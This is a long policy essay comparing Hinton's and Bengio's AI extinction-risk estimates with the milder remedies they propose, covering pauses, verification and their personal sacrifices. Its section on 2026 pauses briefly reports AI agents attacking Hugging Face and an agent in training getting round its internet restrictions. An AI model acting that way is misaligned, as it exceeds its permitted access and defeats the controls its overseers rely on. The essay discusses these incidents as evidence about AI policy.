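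These proposals address the risk that some developers would continue while others stopped. The 2023 letter asked for a pause that included all the key developers, and the British bill would oblige the government to seek an international agreement. Without such an agreement, the bill would restrict Google DeepMind's work in London but not OpenAI's and Anthropic's work in the United States.

Hinton also seems to know that it is a weak argument to say others would carry on. He told the New York Times in 2023 that he regretted his work but consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He was right to call it an excuse, because even if it is true, it doesn't make the work a good idea.

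Bengio's comparison with cloning offers some hope. Many countries prohibit human cloning, and there is no confirmed case of it, although the science is widely known. But a cloned baby would give a company or an army no advantage, whereas a more capable AI might give either a great one. Cloning shows that countries can refrain from a technology they find repugnant, but not that they would give up one they badly want.

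### How realistic a pause looked in 2026

No major company adopted the six-month pause in 2023, so Hinton's prediction was right at first. Several things he had thought unrealistic then happened in 2026.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI went further and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent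 bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Company leaders also began to ask for a slower pace. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* describes the three-step plan that Dario Amodei published in September. Anthropic promised to take the first step regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI and SpaceX backed the call for a slower pace, and more than 1,100 AI workers also called for pacing.

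These events show that a company in a race can stop. OpenAI halted valuable work at short notice while its competitors were still free to continue. But its two-week pause in August was a thirteenth as long as the one proposed in the 2023 letter, and it covered only part of the company's training. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. None had promised to wait for a rival, a regulator or a scientific consensus.

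Amodei did not propose a halt either. He wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and said progress would still seem fast. Hinton thought the companies' calls to slow down were better than nothing but not good enough, according to Ma, and he asked for independent evaluators to test the companies' models.

The companies stopped because of particular accidents, not because anyone convinced them of a 10 percent risk of extinction. This supports Hinton's expectation that governments would accept a halt after a worse accident. It is also a reason to draft the agreement beforehand, because politicians in a crisis will probably use whatever plan is ready.

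The main obstacle to an international halt in 2026 was political. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026), and a halt that includes the United States is not possible while he holds to that. But a government's policy is easier to change than a technical limit. Bengio told CBS News that governments responded quickly to the pandemic without waiting a decade for an international agreement. However, people were already visibly dying of Covid when governments acted, and Bengio admits that the danger from AI is "not yet in front of us".

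Judging by the evidence from 2026, it was too strong to call a short pause by companies "utterly unrealistic". The phrase still fairly describes a worldwide halt in the near future, but not one at some point in the next ten years.

### Whether anyone could check

A government that agreed to stop would want to know that its rivals had stopped too. Inspectors can look for the largest training runs, because these need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity in one place. Research into better software would be harder to detect. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing, because they use their newest systems internally before releasing them.

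Better software also weakens any limit on computing power. If the computing power needed to train a dangerous system halved every year, after five years inspectors would have to look for training runs a thirty-second of the original size, which far more organisations could afford. A halt that lasted decades would therefore need either steadily stricter limits or restrictions on the research itself. As Bengio notes, models can leak and others can copy the methods.

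An intelligence explosion would make cheating on a halt more tempting. If AI research were running at ten times today's pace, a secret project that ignored a six-month halt would gain about five years' worth of progress at today's pace. The same halt would be easier to keep now, when cheating would gain only about six months. This is a good argument for agreeing on a halt early, if there is going to be one.

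But imperfect verification can still be useful. Suppose a halt that everyone obeyed would remove all of a 10 percent risk, and inspectors can prevent four-fifths of the forbidden work. The remaining risk would be 2 percent, or 4 percent if secret projects were twice as dangerous because they were rushed and had no outside scrutiny. Both figures are above the 1 percent that Bengio finds unacceptable, but either would be far better than 10 percent.

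Most of these arguments concern whether a halt would work, not whether the risk would justify one. The exception concerns enforcement, because a government able to inspect every large computer and stop research would itself have dangerous powers. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows every company except its favourite. Bengio already fears that a small group could use AI to establish a dictatorship, so he has a particular reason to ask who would control the inspectors. This danger is a reason to spread the powers among several countries and courts. It would outweigh a 10 percent chance of extinction only if the halt itself made a permanent tyranny about as likely.

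### Asking for less than the risk would justify

A campaigner may believe that only a halt is proportionate but ask for a smaller measure because legislators might pass it. Soares attacked this habit in 2025 in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Yudkowsky work. He accused many people who understand the danger, especially those in Washington, of being "too cowardly" to say what they believe. At one dinner he had encouraged the guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

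Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Hinton and Bengio publicly supported and the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had urged its drafters to say much more about extinction and to include stronger powers. After the veto, one drafter, a friend of his, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed, but Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He asked why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose annual reports.

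Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. He offers better evidence from the publicity for his and Yudkowsky's book. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But praising a book does not commit anyone to voting for a ban, and most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who liked the book in private would endorse it in public. His friend also pointed out that frankness might work in 2025 even if it was not the right approach in 2023.

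Suppose a modest law has a 50 percent chance of passing and would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, while a ban has a 5 percent chance and would lower it by nine. On average, the law would lower the risk by 0.5 points and the ban by 0.45, so the two are nearly equal. If speaking plainly raised the chance of a ban to 10 percent, the ban's average would rise to 0.9 points, nearly twice the law's. Soares and his friend can't settle their argument because nobody knows the actual probabilities.

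Campaigners can also ask for both a ban and a more modest law, unless asking for the ban makes the modest law less likely to pass. In a note to his post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares recommends telling a senator plainly what you believe and then working together wherever your interests overlap. One commenter worried that listeners dismiss anyone who asks them to act on a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares agreed that this was a bad argument to use, and said that people who think the chance is substantial should say so.

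Hinton talks about extinction on television and has told governments to ban superintelligence, but he is more cautious when he describes regulation. In April 2026 he told a conference in Geneva that opponents of regulation compare it to a brake, and that they want "a very fast car with no steering wheel", according to Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026). This is a clever reply to people who think that safety rules will ruin the industry. But steering AI development helps only if there is a safe direction to take, and Hinton told the same audience that we don't know whether we can coexist with superintelligent AI. Until somebody finds out, anyone who took his estimate seriously would want to slow or stop development as well as steer it.

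## What the gap shows about what they came to believe

Hinton and Bengio have both called for a ban on superintelligence, but most of their other proposals would leave much of the risk in place even if every government adopted them. A sceptic may suspect that the two men do not believe their own estimates, based on an old idea in philosophy that we find out what people believe by watching what they do.

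### Ramsey's test

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, gave the idea its classic form in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He described the degree of a belief, roughly, as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". In one of his examples, a traveller takes the road he thinks is probably right, then sees a man across the fields who might direct him. How far the traveller would walk to ask shows how much he doubts the road.

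Suppose the wrong road would delay him by an hour, and he would walk at most six minutes out of his way to ask. His doubt is then 6/60, or 10 percent. If he would walk up to twelve minutes, his doubt is 20 percent. By the same reasoning, someone who sees a 10 percent chance that everybody dies should be willing to give up a great deal to prevent it.

But the calculation assumes that the traveller minds losing an hour, that there is somebody to ask, and that the man knows the way. If the traveller thinks the man has only a one in five chance of knowing, the same six-minute walk implies a doubt of 50 percent, because 0.5 × 0.2 × 60 is 6. An observer who overlooked this would put the traveller's doubt at 10 percent. What people do therefore depends on their aims, their options and what they think will work, as well as on what they believe.

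Ramsey called the psychology behind his method an approximation, most useful for our self-conscious or professional life. Campaigning about AI fits that description, so we can fairly apply the test to Hinton and Bengio if we allow for other causes of their actions.

When Hinton judges other people, he allows that someone can believe AI is dangerous and build it anyway. He told the Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but would "rather have the money", according to Tom's Guide. Another observer could see them building AI and conclude that they don't believe in the danger.

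### Believing it only intellectually

The simplest explanation of the gap is that the two men don't fully believe their own estimates. Hinton came close to admitting this when he told the New Statesman (May 2023) that emotionally he did not believe what he was saying about AI. "I just believe it intellectually," he said, because the thought of machines taking over was "too awful". His interviewer found him more relaxed and amused than his words warranted.

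Hinton's public estimate probably does not overstate what he thinks, since he does not seem to be calmer in private. In February 2023, while he still worked for Google, he sent a private email to Roger Grosse, a colleague at the University of Toronto. Grosse recalls him writing that "we had a good chance of ending humanity in the next 20 years". Hinton's personal estimate is also higher than the pooled one he usually gives. He may still not feel the danger, much as most people know that they will die without feeling it.

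Bengio is a clearer case of someone who accepted an argument without acting on it. When he read Stuart Russell's book in 2019, he understood the case for worrying about control but, he later wrote, had not digested what it meant emotionally for himself and his career. He still thought AI would turn out well with some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Because he did not act on the argument, by Ramsey's test he hardly believed in the danger.

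But he also thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT led him to shorten that forecast, he began acting differently within months. He told Obsolete that nobody knew how to make AI safe and that human-level AI might arrive in five years, so reaching the conclusion was like adding one and one.

Hinton's history is similar. In 2015 he told the New Yorker that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, which is still one of his main arguments. He also thought then that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070. When the New Statesman asked why that had not alarmed him, he answered that things that will happen in his children's lifetime "matter much more than things that aren't". He had the argument for eight years before he acted on it because he thought AI that capable was decades away.

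LeCun complained in 2023 that Hinton had "only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago". The 2015 remark shows that LeCun was not quite right, but Hinton had certainly not thought about remedies for long.

### New views of machines, old views of politics

Perhaps Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about what machines can do but not about politics and economics. If so, their remedies should resemble measures they would have wanted anyway.

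Some of Hinton's remedies do. He told the Guardian in May 2023 that he was a socialist who disliked private ownership of the media and of the "means of computation", according to der Freitag, which published the interview in German. He thought Google behaved as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, since the law obliges it to serve its shareholders. That spring he advised the head of Rishi Sunak's policy unit to tax companies' gains from AI, and suggested she pass this on to the prime minister "but maybe not mention it's called socialism".

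These opinions do not explain why his proposals are mild. A socialist who feared extinction could easily demand that governments take over the AI companies, but Hinton has campaigned much more for an approval system like the one private drug companies already face.

Bengio had worked on the social effects of AI since about 2015. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI and led a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. In 2023 he again turned to familiar kinds of institutions. He wanted a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to summarise research for governments, an agency to harmonise national rules, and a joint research programme like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He also proposed a scheme taken from climate policy, in which countries that agreed on safety standards would trade freely with one another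 and put up trade barriers against the rest.

But he also went well beyond what he had wanted in 2019, when he thought rules on discrimination and weapons would be enough. In his 2023 FAQ he called it safest to put the most powerful AI in the hands of international organisations that do not serve a single company or country. He told Obsolete that governments could take AI "out of the hands of capitalism altogether". His politics changed along with his view of AI, at least on who should own the most powerful systems.

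### Whether the proposals depend on the number

The estimates may also have little to do with the choice of remedies. Hinton's public figure combines other people's opinions, and it was not meant for calculating a budget, since he has said that he gives numbers to show that the risk is serious. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, he added that we may not know exactly how serious it is.

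Bengio did calculate his 20 percent, but he could have given the same reason for acting if his estimate had been 2 percent. He wrote that we should take even a small probability of catastrophe seriously because the harm could be so large. He told Obsolete that it is "not so terrible to regulate", and that regulation would provide "a kind of insurance policy" against things we don't understand well enough.

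The comparison with insurance also shows why the size of the risk matters. People insure their houses without knowing the exact risk of fire, but a man who believed his house had a 20 percent chance of burning down with his family inside would also move them out until someone had replaced the wiring.

If the estimates play no part in choosing the remedies, the remedies should stay the same when the estimates change. Hinton's request for about a third of companies' computing power has hardly changed since 2024, but this is a weak test because his public estimate has hardly changed either.

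### Allowing for what governments will accept

Someone who tones down his requests because he expects governments to refuse should still name a stronger remedy when asked what would be best, as Bengio does. He told Obsolete in 2023 that publicly funded laboratories might be safer than private ones because profit would conflict less with safety, then said that "in the short term, it's not going to happen". He also thought the machines might arrive before governments could agree on treaties.

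He therefore wanted what he called a Plan B, in which a group of democracies would build their own AI to defend against countries or criminals that ignored the rules. They would oversee it jointly so that nobody used it for attack. Someone who expects any single remedy to fail will ask for several. Each may look weak against a 20 percent risk, and critics who judge them separately will underestimate how much he is asking for.

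Hinton also partly fits this explanation. He dismissed a pause as unrealistic in 2023 but signed a call for a ban on superintelligence two years later, when many others were also signing.

### Whether Hinton worries more about misuse

Hinton may think a takeover is a real danger but less pressing than misuse. According to Tom's Guide, he told the podcast The Diary of a CEO that misuse accounts for "most of the risks and all of the short-term risks". HeadTopics' *Nobelpreisträger Geoffrey Hinton warnt vor KI-Gefahren*, a German summary of an interview from late 2026, reports that he ranked extinction by an autonomous AI among the least urgent threats, behind cyberattacks, biological viruses, election manipulation and mass unemployment.

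The summary's introduction says that Hinton does not foresee extinction at all. This contradicts the summary's own text, in which he wants people to take the possibility of AI taking control seriously. In Vienna that October, he mentioned the same four dangers alongside a takeover, and News.at does not report that he ranked them.

If Hinton puts misuse first, his remedies should mostly address misuse. Drug-style approval does, since it works much better against misuse than against a takeover. But since August 2025 he has also spent a lot of time promoting maternal AI, which is aimed almost entirely at preventing a takeover.

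The ranking is also hard to reconcile with his numbers. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies means 800 million expected deaths. To be as bad, a new virus would have to be certain to kill 800 million people. Hinton could reply that criminals are already using AI for cyberattacks, whereas superintelligence may be ten years away. But urgency also depends on how long a remedy takes. If superintelligence arrives in ten years and researchers need twelve to learn to control it, they should have started two years ago. Hinton seems to see this, since he said in September 2026 that Congress might have only a year left to act.

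His concern with misuse helps explain why he talks so much about approving chatbots, but it does not justify asking for weaker safeguards against an AI takeover.

### Raising the alarm

In Cambridge in 2023 Hinton told a lecture audience that he had "decided to shout fire", although he had no remedy and couldn't tell people where to run, the New Statesman reports. That year he also told the Guardian, in an interview quoted by Fortune, "I'm not a policy guy," and described himself as someone who had suddenly become aware of a danger. He told the University of Toronto in an interview that he was "just sounding the alarm". He still held this view of his role in 2026. He says in a documentary that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he has a duty to make full use of it, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*.

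Hinton's account of the danger has stayed almost the same while his remedies have been rather improvised, as one would expect of someone who thinks his job is to raise the alarm. In May 2023 he suggested that people might stay safe by keeping AI dependent on them, so that "it can't do without us". By August 2025 he wanted the dependence to run the other way, with AI looking after people as a mother looks after her baby.

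We can explain the gap between each man's estimate and his remedies without supposing that either is insincere. Bengio wrote detailed proposals for institutions in 2023, agreed that November to lead an international report on the science of AI risk, and now runs a laboratory. His requests are probably modest because he expects governments to move slowly and wants several defences. Hinton's are probably modest because he is confident about the danger but much less sure how to avert it.

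### What their warnings cost them

A sacrifice is better evidence of belief than a statement, but only if a person without the belief would probably not have made it. Hinton's departure from Google is weaker evidence than it first appears. He was 75. Heaven reports in *Erschreckend, wenn man das sieht* that, days before announcing his departure, Hinton said he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering many details, and that he was still good at it but not as good as before. He also wanted to do more philosophical work and to discuss safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business.

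Suppose a researcher who feared catastrophe had a 90 percent chance of leaving that year, and one of the same age who didn't had a 45 percent chance of retiring anyway. If we began with even odds that he was afraid, his leaving would raise the probability to 67 percent. For a 45-year-old researcher, who might have only a 5 percent chance of leaving without the fear, it would rise to 95 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much a researcher's age affects what we can infer from his leaving.

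We learn more from what Hinton did next. He could have retired quietly, but he chose to spend his late seventies arguing in public, including with LeCun, a friend of several decades. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Weiß er etwas, das wir nicht wissen?* describes him as putting his reputation at risk. He did to some extent, but the warnings also made him far more famous, so we cannot treat his reputation simply as something he sacrificed.

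Some colleagues thought Hinton had acted late. Michael Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre in May 2023 that researchers like Hinton had supported Google for years while fully aware of its approach. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it isn't much evidence about Hinton's beliefs, because he says he became worried only a few months before he left Google.

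According to the Greek site Newsbomb, Hinton told BBC Newsnight in January 2026 that it made him very sad to have spent his life developing something so dangerous, but that others would have developed it without him. He didn't think he would have decided differently with the knowledge he had at the time. His answer is consistent with a high estimate of the risk, because if other people would have built the same machines, the world would be about as dangerous without him.

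Bengio gave up more. He had worked on the principles of intelligence since the 1980s, and in 2023 he began to doubt whether this work fitted his values. The BBC ran a headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work, and the New Statesman repeated it. Bengio denies saying this. He had called the situation "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers and identities around the idea of doing good.

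In an August 2023 essay, Bengio explained why the change was hard. Most people want to think their work helps others. A researcher who suspects their work might destroy others can escape the thought by ignoring it or looking for a reassuring argument, and Bengio believes he had been "looking the other way" himself. Some days he still wished he could brush the thoughts aside. He was also thinking of his grandson, then 20 months old.

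Bengio's conversion is fairly good evidence because his pride and his career both gave him reasons to reject the conclusion. But those pressures may now work the other way, since a scientist who has publicly reversed his position and founded an organisation would find it painful to reverse it again. Bengio warned both sides about this when he wrote that researchers should avoid becoming the staunch advocate of a single view. He compared the two sides to machine-learning models that fit the same data equally well but make very different predictions where the data are thin.

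Even a great sacrifice shows only that the person's estimate is above some minimum. Bengio might have changed his research as readily for a 2 percent risk of catastrophe as for a 20 percent risk, so the change shows that he takes the danger seriously but not that his number is right.

### Where their expertise ends

Hinton and Bengio know more than almost anyone about how neural networks learn, but their remedies depend largely on law, economics and diplomacy. Regulators have to write rules that companies cannot evade, finance ministries have to pay for them, and diplomats have to persuade rival countries to agree to them. When the two men design remedies badly, that is very little evidence about whether they are right about the danger from AI.

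Hinton and Bengio make small mistakes when they leave their own subject. Bengio told Obsolete that safety makes up about 97 percent of the cost of designing a drug. He gave no source, and drug trials also test whether the medicine works. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would soon read scans better than they could, but hospitals still need radiologists. His forecast was about jobs, and it left out most of what determines whether a hospital hires anyone.

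Officials who admire the two men should be just as cautious. Hinton's Nobel Prize is no reason to think that an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration is the best way to regulate AI. Legislators should ask lawyers and regulators, some of whom may know much better ways to achieve what he wants.

Their expertise does not cover the whole diagnosis either. Bengio says that he is not an ethics expert, and that estimating the probabilities in his formula takes a background in several fields besides AI. He is well placed to judge A, whether people will soon know how to build cheap superhuman AI, and C, whether someone will make it dangerously misaligned. Criminologists, biologists and security experts may know more about B, which depends on how many people would deliberately cause a catastrophe, and D, which depends on how well our defences would work.

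Bengio's estimate of a 20 percent risk of catastrophe assumed a 50 percent chance that defences fail. If a security expert persuaded us that this chance was only 10 percent, the risk would fall to 4 percent, even if Bengio were right about everything to do with AI.

Some critics think the public defers too much to people who build AI. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where reporters treat industry insiders with awe and dismiss their critics as sceptics. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that regulations built around a "future fantasy" would distract from governing the technology that exists. According to the article, very few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is already conscious.

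Bender is right that we need many kinds of expertise, particularly to choose remedies. But Prospect adds that the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the probabilities, which does not answer Hinton. We can know why journalists are impressed by him without knowing whether a superintelligent machine would obey people, and his knowledge of neural networks is relevant to that second question.

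### When inconsistency should count against them

There is a reasonable case for giving less weight to people whose actions don't match their words. If they have not thought through what a 10 percent risk of extinction would require, they may not have thought carefully about the estimate itself. Jensen Huang was blunter, saying in October 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had proved wrong, according to Ajker Patrika.

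Huang's claim is too strong. Hinton was right about neural networks for decades while most of his field thought them hopeless. In 1986 he handed his paper on backpropagation to Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, who left the room without reading it. But Hinton may have learned from being right to trust his intuition too much. The New Statesman noted that he was relying on it again when he warned about AI, and having been right about neural networks does not mean he is right about the danger.

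How much an inconsistency matters depends on what it concerns. Suppose a witness to a car crash says the driver was doing 50 miles an hour, and later says 80, where the limit is 30. We shouldn't rely on either speed, but on both accounts the driver was going too fast. If the witness also suggests a poor new design for the junction, that has almost no bearing on the driver's speed.

Hinton's estimates are like the two speeds. He has given figures from 10 percent to more than 50 percent. His intuition in May 2023 was that "we're toast", and in late 2026 he said, "My gut is that we're still in control," according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since we could be in control now and lose it later, but they show that his feelings vary. No policy should depend on whether he says 10 percent or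 20. His vague ideas about regulation are more like the design for the junction.

Inconsistency counts for more when people could easily do what their belief requires but don't. If a man says that a lift is about to fall but rides it every day, we doubt him, because he could take the stairs. In 2023 Hinton had money invested in Cohere, an AI company. Selling would have been easy and would have made his testimony a little stronger, though it would hardly have slowed the company. Neither he nor Bengio can stop AI development alone, so its continuing is no evidence about what they believe.

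The objection is much stronger against the heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, because each could halt his own company's work. Even so, disbelief is only one possible reason they haven't. They may want the money, as Hinton thinks, or expect a more reckless rival to take their place.

People's interests also affect how far we should trust their claims. Bengio's laboratory depends on governments believing that his design for safe AI might work, so we should check what he says about the design more carefully than what he says about the danger. Hinton uses a similar test when he defends Dario Amodei of Anthropic. HeadTopics reports that Hinton called it complete nonsense to treat Amodei's warnings as a way of making the company look powerful, since they could wreck its plans to sell shares.

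The gap would be strong evidence that Hinton and Bengio don't believe their estimates if governments offered a strict, verifiable ban on superintelligence and the two men opposed it without a good reason. Nobody has made them that offer. The closest thing to it was the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition, which both men signed, though signing required little sacrifice.
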